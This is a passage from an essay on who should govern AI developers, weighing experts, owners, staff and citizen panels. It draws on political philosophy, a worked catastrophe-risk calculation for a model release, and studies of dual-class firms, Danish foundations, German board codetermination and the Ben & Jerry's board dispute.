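After consulting members of the public, OpenAI changed its Model Spec and Anthropic added a principle for a model that it sold to the public. OpenAI also published its participants' answers and acknowledged that it had rejected some of their proposals. Outsiders can use the data to check whether OpenAI described the participants' views fairly, which they could not do with a private focus group.

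This reply is convincing about small changes, but neither company is known to have adopted a rule it strongly opposed. The companies might have made easy, broadly popular changes without a consultation. The Oversight Board has shown more power, because it has made Meta restore posts that Meta wanted to remove.

There are also good reasons not to bind a company to every result. OpenAI's participants compared possible answers to one request at a time. Someone might reasonably want a chatbot to write her a persuasive political message without considering the risk of millions of people receiving messages tailored to them. OpenAI's reviewers did consider that risk. A thousand unelected recruits also have a fairly weak claim to overrule everyone else, especially when the company picked the examples they saw.

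A company could answer part of Arnstein's objection by promising in advance to follow the result on a narrow question, as Meta did with individual posts. It could also let an outside body choose the questions. OpenAI and Anthropic asked people how a chatbot should talk about politics or treat people with disabilities, but not whether to release a model dangerously good at hacking, or on what terms to sell it to an army.

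## Who ought to hold control: experts, owners, staff or the public?

OpenAI and Anthropic have asked the public for advice without promising to take it. Whether they owed the public more depends on who has the best claim to decide. Philosophers and economists have made cases for experts, owners, staff, and the public, who have to live with the results.

### Experts

In *The Republic*, Plato describes a ship to argue for rule by experts. Its captain knows little about navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, although none has learned to steer and they insist that steering can't be taught. Only someone who studies the stars, winds and seasons is fit to steer, but the crew call him a useless star-gazer.

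An AI developer's researchers could say much the same about their critics, most of whom have never tested a frontier model. But Plato also held that a true pilot works for the sailors' good rather than his own, and he would not let his ruling class own land or gold. A founder with $20 billion in shares would not meet that condition, however much he knew about AI.

Jason Brennan's case for rule by the knowledgeable requires less of the rulers. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) imagines three juries: one ignores the evidence, another relies on conspiracy theories, and a third convicts a man for being Muslim. He argues that nobody would have a duty to accept their verdicts, even if the defendants were guilty. He concludes that it is unjust to force a high-stakes decision on people unless competent people made it in a competent way. He would therefore let only sufficiently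 informed citizens vote, perhaps by requiring them to pass an exam.

Brennan is writing about governments, which can use force. A developer doesn't force anyone to use its model, but it can expose people to a danger they never agreed to, and undue risk is one of Brennan's main reasons for the principle. The principle also applies to each decision separately. A jury may not convict carelessly just because it judged every earlier case well. Likewise, brilliant researchers would violate the principle if they rushed a safety test to meet a launch date.

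David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Estlund thinks political power needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Expertise alone can't provide one, because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

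Estlund's second objection, in *Why Not Epistocracy?*, is that educated people may share a bias that cancels out the benefit of their education. This applies well to AI companies, because people who think nobody should build advanced AI rarely apply for jobs building it. A company's researchers could therefore know far more than the public and still, as a group, underestimate the danger.

Brennan replies that he only wants to stop incompetent people from being the boss, not to make experts the boss. He concedes that reasonable people would dispute any exam, but thinks an imperfect exam is less unjust than letting ignorant voters decide. Mulligan goes further in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, arguing that Estlund's standard is so demanding that democracy would fail it too.

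Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that well-designed elections tend to put unusually competent people in office while still giving everyone a vote, which avoids Estlund's objections. If they are right, technical regulators appointed by an elected government have a better claim to control AI than equally skilled researchers hired by a company.

### Owners and founders

The economic case for control by owners rests on incentives. Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, defines a firm's owners as the people who have the right both to control it and to keep whatever it earns after paying everyone else. If the people in control couldn't keep the earnings, they would have little reason to run the firm efficiently. Langlois (2026), in *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design*, accepts that the law creates corporations but argues that shareholders still own them. Some legal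 scholars disagree, saying that shareholders don't really own a corporation because the law creates it.

Hansmann compares the groups that deal with a firm, such as investors, workers, suppliers and customers. Let *O*(*j*) be the cost of ownership by group *j*, including the cost of supervising managers and settling disagreements. Let *K*(*i*, *j*) be the cost to group *i* of making contracts with a firm that group *j* owns. The most efficient owner is the group with the lowest total of

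*O*(*j*) + Σ *K*(*i*, *j*)

where the sum covers every group *i*. Investors often come out ahead because contracts protect them poorly. A firm that had borrowed all its money could gamble with it or pay it out, and leave the lenders with the losses.

However, the sum leaves out people who have no dealings with the firm, and they would bear nearly all of the loss in a catastrophe. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested.

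Founders reply, as Meta's board and Anthropic both argue, that secure control lets them wait when impatient investors would rush. Secure control removes one source of pressure, but it gives founders no new reason to consider harm to people outside the company, so a lot depends on their character. Governments could instead make companies pay for the harm they cause. This works well for a data leak, but no company could pay for millions of deaths.

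Hansmann's theory also suggests that some firms shouldn't have owners. A nursing home can save money by sedating its patients, and their families may never find out. A nonprofit home has less reason to do this because nobody is allowed to pocket the savings. Customers also can't easily see how safe an AI model is, which is a good argument for a nonprofit parent or for trustees without shares. But nonprofit managers don't lose their own money when they waste capital, and a nonprofit can survive long after it has stopped being useful.

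### Staff

Robert Dahl, a political scientist, thought that if democracy is right for a state, it is right for a company too. *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia* (Dahl, 1987) proposes firms in which each worker has one vote. In larger firms, the workers elect a board that chooses the top executives. Dahl thought workers were at least as qualified for this as shareholders, who depend on managers for their information. His main example was Mondragon, a group of cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country. Its bank had helped start about a hundred firms in 25 years, and only one had failed.

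In *Private Government*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson compares the ordinary workplace to a government whose subjects must obey superiors they can neither elect nor remove, and who have no right to be consulted about their orders. Her description fits the Google engineers who asked the company to refuse military work and had to accept its decision or leave.

One objection is that employees could leave. Mayer (2001), in *Robert Dahl and the Right to Workplace Democracy*, argues that people choose to join a firm, whereas most people are born into a state, so employees can give up a vote that citizens are entitled to. Anderson answers that Mussolini was a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. This is persuasive for someone who can only choose between similar bosses, but much less so for an AI researcher with several excellent job offers.

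Hansmann objects that shared control appears to be expensive when owners' interests differ. His evidence is that when a firm has many owners, they nearly always have very similar interests. For example, farmers' marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop, although handling several would spread their risks. Leading law firms once commonly divided profits strictly by age, apparently to avoid arguments about who deserved more.

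On this evidence, an AI developer looks like a poor candidate for employee ownership, because its researchers, salespeople and lawyers want different things and it needs far more capital than a law firm. Hansmann suggests that growing capital needs may be part of why investment banks moved away from employee ownership. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) nevertheless recommends employee-owned firms as an alternative to the few companies that dominate AI.

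Dahl could answer that a just arrangement may be worth its drawbacks, and that Mondragon limited them by training managers and providing its own finance. Hansmann's evidence is also about full ownership, so it is weaker against a narrower right, such as a staff veto over certain contracts. Mondragon's members can't sell a stake in their firm, so employees of a developer organised that way would not be waiting to sell shares after a big release, though they would still divide the profits.

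But an argument about who should govern workers doesn't show that workers should decide what risks everyone else faces. Dahl wanted elected governments to set limits on what his self-governing firms could do.

### The public

*Participatory AI* (2025) starts from the principle that the people a technology affects should control it. This principle gives nearly everyone a claim to some control over AI developers. Someone who loses her job to a chatbot has more at stake than someone who asks it for recipes, but the principle doesn't settle how much control each should have.

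*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) applies a similar idea to the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. Anthropic explained its reasoning at length, but Abiri argues that explaining a rule to the public doesn't give a company the authority to make it. Abiri thinks only public institutions can have that authority, and suggests letting citizens help draft the principles.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore would give power to citizens chosen by lot, as courts choose jurors. The Nation (2026) quotes her as saying that "electoral democracy is beyond repair". *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) applied the idea to AI. She has advised OpenAI on its Democratic Inputs programme, and returned to the subject in August 2026 with *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*.

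Landemore argues, in part, that ordinary people would decide well. A review in Democracy Journal retells the famous example of a crowd guessing an animal's weight, in which the median guess was almost exactly right. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* adds that, according to supporters, random selection brings together varied knowledge and avoids the polarisation of ordinary politics.

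Brennan doubts that such results carry over to real politics. Wrong guesses cancel out when some are too high and others too low, but asking more people won't help if almost everybody underestimates a kind of disaster that has never happened. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which argues for public influence over how developers build AI, acknowledges that nobody has yet found a good way to consult non-experts about highly technical choices.

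Speed and secrecy are also problems for a citizens' panel. In Dahl's version, a thousand randomly chosen members would spend a year on one issue, and a developer may release several models in that time. To judge a model that is good at hacking, the members might need to see exactly what it can break into, and a thousand people would struggle to keep that secret.

A panel could decide in advance how much extra risk is acceptable for how much benefit, rather than approve each model, and a small group with security clearance could apply the rule. *The Right to AI* (2025) suggests a similar division for dangerous fields such as aviation, where communities would set the goals and specialists the technical details. Dahl wanted independent professional associations to choose his panel's scientific advisers, so that the government couldn't pick people who agreed with it.

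### One release, several answers

Suppose a new model would give each of a billion users $100 more in benefits than they pay for it, and would earn the company $25 billion. Releasing it would also raise the chance of a catastrophe that kills 100 million people by some small probability *p*. If we value each life at $10 million, the catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion. An impartial expert who counts everyone's gains and losses equally would release the model if

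$125 billion > *p* × $1,000 trillion, or *p* < 1 in 8,000

The owners see different numbers. If the company is worth $1 trillion and the catastrophe would destroy it, owners who cared only about money would release the model if

$25 billion > *p* × $1 trillion, or *p* < 1 in 40

The owners would accept 200 times as much risk as the impartial expert. So would an employee who thought only about her shares, because the ratio of her gains to her losses is the same as theirs.

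In a world of 8 billion people, each person would have a 1 in 80 chance of dying in the catastrophe. A self-interested user would therefore weigh her $100 against *p* × $125,000, and accept the risk if *p* were below 1 in 1,250. Someone who didn't use the model would face the same risk and get nothing in return.

| Who decides | What they count | Highest risk they accept |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial expert | Everyone's gains and losses | 1 in 8,000 |
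| Owners | Their money | 1 in 40 |
| Staff with shares | Their shares | 1 in 40 |
| Users | Their own benefit and safety | 1 in 1,250 |
| Everyone else | Their own safety | None |

If the true risk is 1 in 5,000, a panel drawn from the model's users would approve the release, while one drawn from the whole world would probably reject it. Who is included in the lottery could therefore matter more than anything the panel discusses. If the risk is only 1 in 100,000, self-interested non-users would block a model that does far more good than harm, so broad control can be too cautious as well as too reckless.

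Real people are less selfish than this. Some founders and researchers worry a great deal about catastrophes, and members of a citizens' panel may well think about other people. But an owner must overcome a much stronger financial temptation than a randomly chosen citizen does.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

The size of *p* is a factual question, though a very hard one. If everyone knew it was 1 in a billion, most of the dispute about this release would disappear. Whether a competitor is about to release a similar model is also a factual question, and the answer affects how much danger a delay would prevent.

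Brennan and Landemore both care about good decisions but expect them from different people, so their disagreement is largely about facts. Researchers could test their views by giving the same safety reports to a panel of experts and a panel of randomly chosen citizens, then comparing each panel's forecasts with what later happened. This test would work much better for common harms than for catastrophes, which are too rare to check many forecasts against.

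No experiment could settle the dispute between Brennan and Estlund, because Estlund already accepts that experts might make better decisions. He thinks their authority would still need a justification that others could reasonably accept. Hansmann and Dahl disagree partly about how well worker-run firms perform, and partly about whether having a say at work matters for its own sake, which Hansmann leaves out of his calculation.

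The impartial expert also makes a value judgment in allowing large gains for users to outweigh a risk to people who gain nothing. Many people would call that unfair, even if the total benefit were enormous. Others would say that killing 100 million people at once is worse than the same number of separate deaths, because it could destroy a whole society.

DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* proposes roughly that experts say what is possible and the public says what is desirable. Under that division, whoever picks the risk estimate can still decide whether a model is released. This would happen if, for example, the public set the limit at 1 in 8,000 and the evidence was consistent with any risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The public's rule would therefore have to cover what happens when estimates disagree, and at least one estimate should come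 from people the company doesn't pay.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) recommends that control be shared among several partly independent groups, including developers, large investors and the businesses that use AI, each with its own way of applying pressure. If several groups could each halt a release, one group's blind spot or greed would be less likely to cause a disaster. This makes sense when a mistaken release could be irreversible and a mistaken delay costs a few months of sales. It is harder to defend for a model that would help doctors save thousands of lives a month, so someone would also need the power to end a delay.

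## Do companies run by founders, foundations or staff representatives behave differently?

Arguments about who should control an AI developer depend partly on how founders, trustees or staff would behave once they had control. Other industries have decades of evidence on this, though most of it is about profit rather than safety.

### Founders with extra votes

In *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026), University of Florida finance professor Jay Ritter calculated what investors earned on 9,253 companies that listed on American stock markets between 1980 and 2024. He measured returns from the closing price on the first day of trading for up to three years, and compared each company with an established one of similar size and similar price relative to its assets.

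| Companies | Number | Average return | Difference from similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, more than one share class | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 points |
| Technology, one share class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 points |
| Other industries, more than one share class | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 points |
| Other industries, one share class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 points |

Technology companies with extra-vote shares did much better than other technology companies, while in other industries the share structure made little difference.

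MSCI's *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* (2026) seems to contradict this. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, studied 63 American companies that each raised at least $1 billion when they listed between 2011 and 2021. The median company with unequal votes trailed the market by 22.4 percentage points a year, compared with 16 points for companies with equal votes. Shares in 79% of the companies with unequal votes also fell more than 70% from a peak, compared with 50% of those with equal votes.

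Part of the explanation may be that Ritter reports averages and MSCI reports medians. If nine of ten companies each lose 30% and the other gains 600%, the average is a gain of 33% but the median is a loss of 30%. Founder control may be associated with a few enormous successes and many failures. MSCI's groups are also small, with 30 companies each.

Neither set of returns shows how well founders run their companies. If investors expect a founder to waste money, they pay less for her shares at the start, and their later returns can look normal. Other researchers therefore study a company's value directly, usually with Tobin's q, which is the company's market value divided by the book value of its assets.

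*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) matched companies that had extra-vote shares with similar companies that didn't. At the end of the year they listed, the companies with extra-vote shares had a 14% higher Tobin's q, a measure of market value relative to assets. That advantage faded, and seven to nine years after listing they were valued lower than their matches. According to *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026), a survey of the research, only companies with founder-managers under 49 had the early advantage.

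Founders tend to sell shares over time while keeping their votes, so they lose less money when they make mistakes. That could explain the decline. But Cremers and colleagues warn that the early advantage may come from investors' excitement about the company rather than from founder control. When investors compete to buy shares, the founder can demand extra votes, and the excitement later wears off.

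*The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026) addresses part of this problem by following companies that changed their share structure between 1971 and 2022. About 230 added extra-vote shares and about 350 removed them. When a company added them, its q rose by 0.21 compared with companies that kept equal votes. That gain had essentially disappeared ten years later, but the company's patent output stayed higher. The two groups had moved in parallel before the change, which makes it less likely that the companies that switched were already improving faster. But they still chose when to switch, and may have known something outsiders didn't.

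The explanation that Kim and colleagues give is that a founder works harder if nobody can throw her out once the hard work is done, but takes more for herself the longer she stays. In their model, a founder who puts in effort *x* produces cash flow of *xe*^(*gt*) in year *t*, where *g* is the growth rate, and diverts a fraction of it to perks and favourite projects:

*b*(*t*) = φ(1 − *e*^(−τ*t*))

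Here φ is the most she would ever take and τ is how fast she gets there. If shareholders can dismiss her, they do, and keep all of the cash flow. But she foresees this and puts in less effort at the start. Protecting her therefore gives shareholders more in year *t* only if

(1 − *b*(*t*)) × (effort if protected) > (effort if not protected)

Suppose a protected founder puts in 20% more effort, φ is 30% and τ is 0.1. Shareholders gain from protecting her until she is taking a sixth of the cash flow, after about eight years.

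One remedy is a sunset clause, which ends the extra votes after a set time. Cremers and colleagues' evidence tends to support letting outside shareholders vote on the structure seven years after listing. Kim and colleagues reply that a founder who knows her protection will end may work less from the beginning. They found that removing extra votes initially lowered the value of companies without a sunset clause but had no clear effect on the value of companies with one. They think founders with sunset clauses had probably put in less extra effort to begin with.

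Extra votes also protect chief executives less than one might expect. Adams and Ferreira describe a study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman that matched each of 79 companies with extra-vote shares to two companies without them. About 7% of chief executives in each group left per year for reasons unrelated to a takeover. The main difference was that companies with extra-vote shares were half as likely to be bought.

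But this is weak evidence about Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk, because many chief executives of such companies don't hold the extra votes themselves. Among companies that listed with extra-vote shares between 1988 and 2017, nearly 60% had a chief executive with less than a tenth of the votes. Adams and Ferreira find the evidence inconclusive on whether extra-vote shares raise or lower a company's value.

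### Companies that belong to foundations

In Denmark, nonprofit foundations control many ordinary businesses, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. Such a foundation has no owners. Its main duty under its charter is typically to keep the company, and its board members usually choose their own successors.

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with tens of thousands of others from 2003 to 2012. The foundation-owned companies relied less on debt. Shareholders' money funded 52% of their assets on average, compared with 42% at the other companies. They also lost fewer managers, after adjusting for the larger size of their management teams, and 1.5% of them closed or disappeared in a merger, compared with 2.8% of the others.

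However, foundation-owned companies were no better at avoiding closure than family-owned ones, so a committed owner of any sort may be enough to keep a company going. Foundation-owned companies were also much larger, averaging 817 employees against 38, though Thomsen and colleagues found similar results among large companies alone.

Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* (2015) makes the much bolder claim that foundation-owned companies live five times longer than other companies. The closure rates above suggest a lifespan less than twice as long. Comparing ages is also misleading because founders usually give a company to a foundation only after it has succeeded, while many ordinary companies fail long before that point.

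Economists have long expected foundation-owned companies to be less profitable, because no one at the foundation gains personally when the business does well. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) compared listed foundation-owned companies around the world from 2001 to 2020 with family- or investor-controlled companies of similar size in the same industries. The foundation-owned companies were at least as profitable and as highly valued. They also did better in life sciences, where outsiders struggle to judge quality.

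The results don't show that foundation ownership makes a company more profitable, because founders choose whether to adopt it. Thomsen (2026), in *Hvad viser forskningen om den danske fondsmodel som ejerform?*, explains that foundation ownership is rare outside Denmark because a founder must usually give away most of her fortune. A founder willing to do that may already have built an unusually patient company.

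Foundations also paid for much of this research. Thomsen and colleagues disclosed in a 2019 corrigendum that nine foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had funded the project behind the 2018 study. The findings may still be right, but independent researchers should try to replicate them.

A foundation can also use its control to try to make a company more competitive, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did in 2025. The foundation has about 77% of Novo Nordisk's votes but only about 28% of its shares. The company was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs. The board wanted to replace members gradually, but the foundation wanted faster change. In October the company announced that its chair and six other directors would leave, and the foundation's chair took over as the company's chair.

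### Staff on the board

In most studies, it is hard to separate the effects of staff representation from other differences between companies that adopt it and those that don't. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) separates them much better by using a sudden change in German law. Until August 1994, new stock corporations generally had to give a third of their supervisory board seats to staff representatives. The reform exempted smaller companies that incorporated later, but older ones had to keep the seats. Two similar companies could therefore have permanently different boards because one had incorporated a few months earlier.

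Jäger and colleagues compared companies from just before the change with those from just after it. Older companies might differ anyway, so they also checked limited liability companies, which the reform didn't affect. The effect of the staff seats is then

(older − newer stock corporations) − (older − newer limited liability companies)

For example, if older stock corporations had 50% more capital than newer ones, and older limited liability companies had 10% more than newer ones, the staff seats would account for about 40 percentage points of the difference.

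Companies with staff on the board had 40% to 50% more long-term capital, such as buildings and machines, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the study. Many economists had expected staff seats to discourage investment. They reasoned that staff with a say on the board could demand higher pay once the owners had bought an expensive machine, and that owners who foresaw this might not buy it. The study found that wages didn't rise and staff didn't get a larger share of the company's income.

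The published abstract states more cautiously that shared control "if anything" increases investment. The evidence that staff seats didn't reduce investment is therefore stronger than the evidence for an increase of any particular size. An earlier version of the study found that companies with staff on the board outsourced less work, which suggests the representatives had some influence even though they didn't raise pay.

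The study doesn't show what would happen if staff had a majority. With a third of the seats, staff representatives could argue and get information, but shareholders could still outvote them. German unions also negotiate pay for whole industries, which left them less to change as board members.

### What happened to Ben & Jerry's independent board?

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let an independent board protect the ice cream maker's social mission. Unilever and the board had little public conflict over this until their 2021 dispute about sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank.

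Ben & Jerry's and Unilever settled their first lawsuit in 2022, but Ben & Jerry's and its independent directors sued again in November 2024. *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026) reports that they accused Unilever of suppressing statements about Gaza and President Trump, forcing out a chief executive who supported the brand's activism, and failing to pay $4.5 million it had promised in the settlement. Unilever denied censoring the brand and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

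Unilever spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in 2025. That December, Anuradha Mittal lost her position as chair of Ben & Jerry's independent board. Magnum accused her of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal sued Unilever and Magnum for defamation, saying they had tried to discredit her because she supported Palestinian rights.

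On August 21, 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever, and part of an eighth. He ruled that the 2000 agreement didn't let the independent directors or the brand's charitable foundation sue on the company's behalf, even over who sits on the board. *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026) notes that some claims about payments and governance survived. The directors can still challenge new rules about who may join the board and sue on their own behalf over the missed payments.

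Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors for the independent board and a plan to replace the foundation. In *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), co-founder Ben Cohen says the company appointed the directors improperly to weaken the mission's independence. A spokesperson replied that the appointments gave the brand the governance the 2000 agreement called for. The foundation had warned in July that its work was at risk because its funding had stopped, according to *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (Harvey, 2026). Magnum said it remained "firmly committed" to funding the foundation.

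The protections lasted about two decades, which is impressive for a promise made during a sale, but they worked poorly once the mission became expensive or embarrassing for the owner. If Magnum is right about Mittal, someone needed the power to remove her. But an owner with that power can also remove people for defending the mission effectively. The agreement would have been much stronger if it had let a neutral outsider decide such disputes and had clearly given the directors the right to sue.

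### Which findings apply to AI developers?

**Foundations.** A foundation's control of the board should carry over well to AI developers, because it depends on voting rights rather than on the industry. Its financial patience is less likely to carry over. A brewer can grow slowly using its own profits, while Anthropic needs growing sales to meet its computing commitments. Schröder and Thomsen also found that unlisted foundation-owned companies invested more and earned higher profits than listed ones. They suggest that outside shareholders who want quick earnings can weaken a foundation's long-term focus. If so, the OpenAI Foundation may find it harder to be patient once OpenAI goes public.

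The survival figures are even weaker evidence. A Danish foundation usually tries to keep its company in business, whereas the OpenAI Foundation is supposed to put the safety of humanity first, even if that harms the company. An AI developer could survive for a century because its owner never took an expensive precaution, so its survival would not show that the owner had put safety first.

**Founders.** The evidence that founder control helps most in the early years applies better to SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, than to Alphabet and Meta, which listed in 2004 and 2012. Alphabet and Meta may be exceptions to the average pattern, in which their founders would have lost their advantage by now, because both companies have been far more successful than average. AI developers also change much faster than most companies in these studies. A vote on SpaceX's extra-vote shares seven years after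 its listing would come in 2033, after Musk had decided whether to release many generations of models.

**Staff.** The German study suggests that investors needn't be alarmed if a developer gives staff a minority of board seats. It gives no reason to think those staff would slow the company down. If anything, companies with staff on the board built more, which at an AI developer could mean more data centres and larger models. Unlike most of the German workers, AI researchers often own valuable shares. Anthropic's staff have a weaker right than the German workers did, because they vote only in a dispute over one seat.

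The Ben & Jerry's case shows that a contractual promise to protect a company's mission is of limited use to people who aren't entitled to enforce it. It is a single case, and far more money is at stake in AI, but the legal point applies there too. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee also relies on a contract. The Foundation can presumably sue if the company breaks it, which puts the Foundation in a better position than Ben & Jerry's directors, but most of the people who would have to approve that lawsuit also sit on the company's board.

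The biggest gap in the evidence concerns harm to other people. Nearly all of these studies measure profit, share prices, survival, investment or wages, and some of those measures can improve when a company becomes more dangerous. For example, if a developer saves $1 billion by skipping safety tests and the public would bear any harm, its shareholders gain about $1 billion and its Tobin's q rises.

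*Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) comes closer than most studies to measuring harm. It compared listed foundation-owned companies with others of similar size in the same industry from 2003 to 2020. The foundation-owned companies had better environmental and social ratings, and promised larger cuts in emissions after the 2015 Paris climate agreement. This is mildly encouraging for OpenAI's structure. But better ratings and larger promises don't show that the companies polluted less, and a company that cuts its emissions may still take reckless risks with a new technology.

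We would learn only slowly from studying AI developers themselves, because there are so few of them. Suppose there were ten foundation-owned developers, which closed at a rate of 1.5% a year, and ten others, which closed at 2.8%. Over ten years, we would expect 1.5 closures in the first group and 2.8 in the second. About a third of the time, the foundation-owned group would have at least as many closures as the other by chance. Catastrophes are much rarer than closures, so we would learn even less from counting them.
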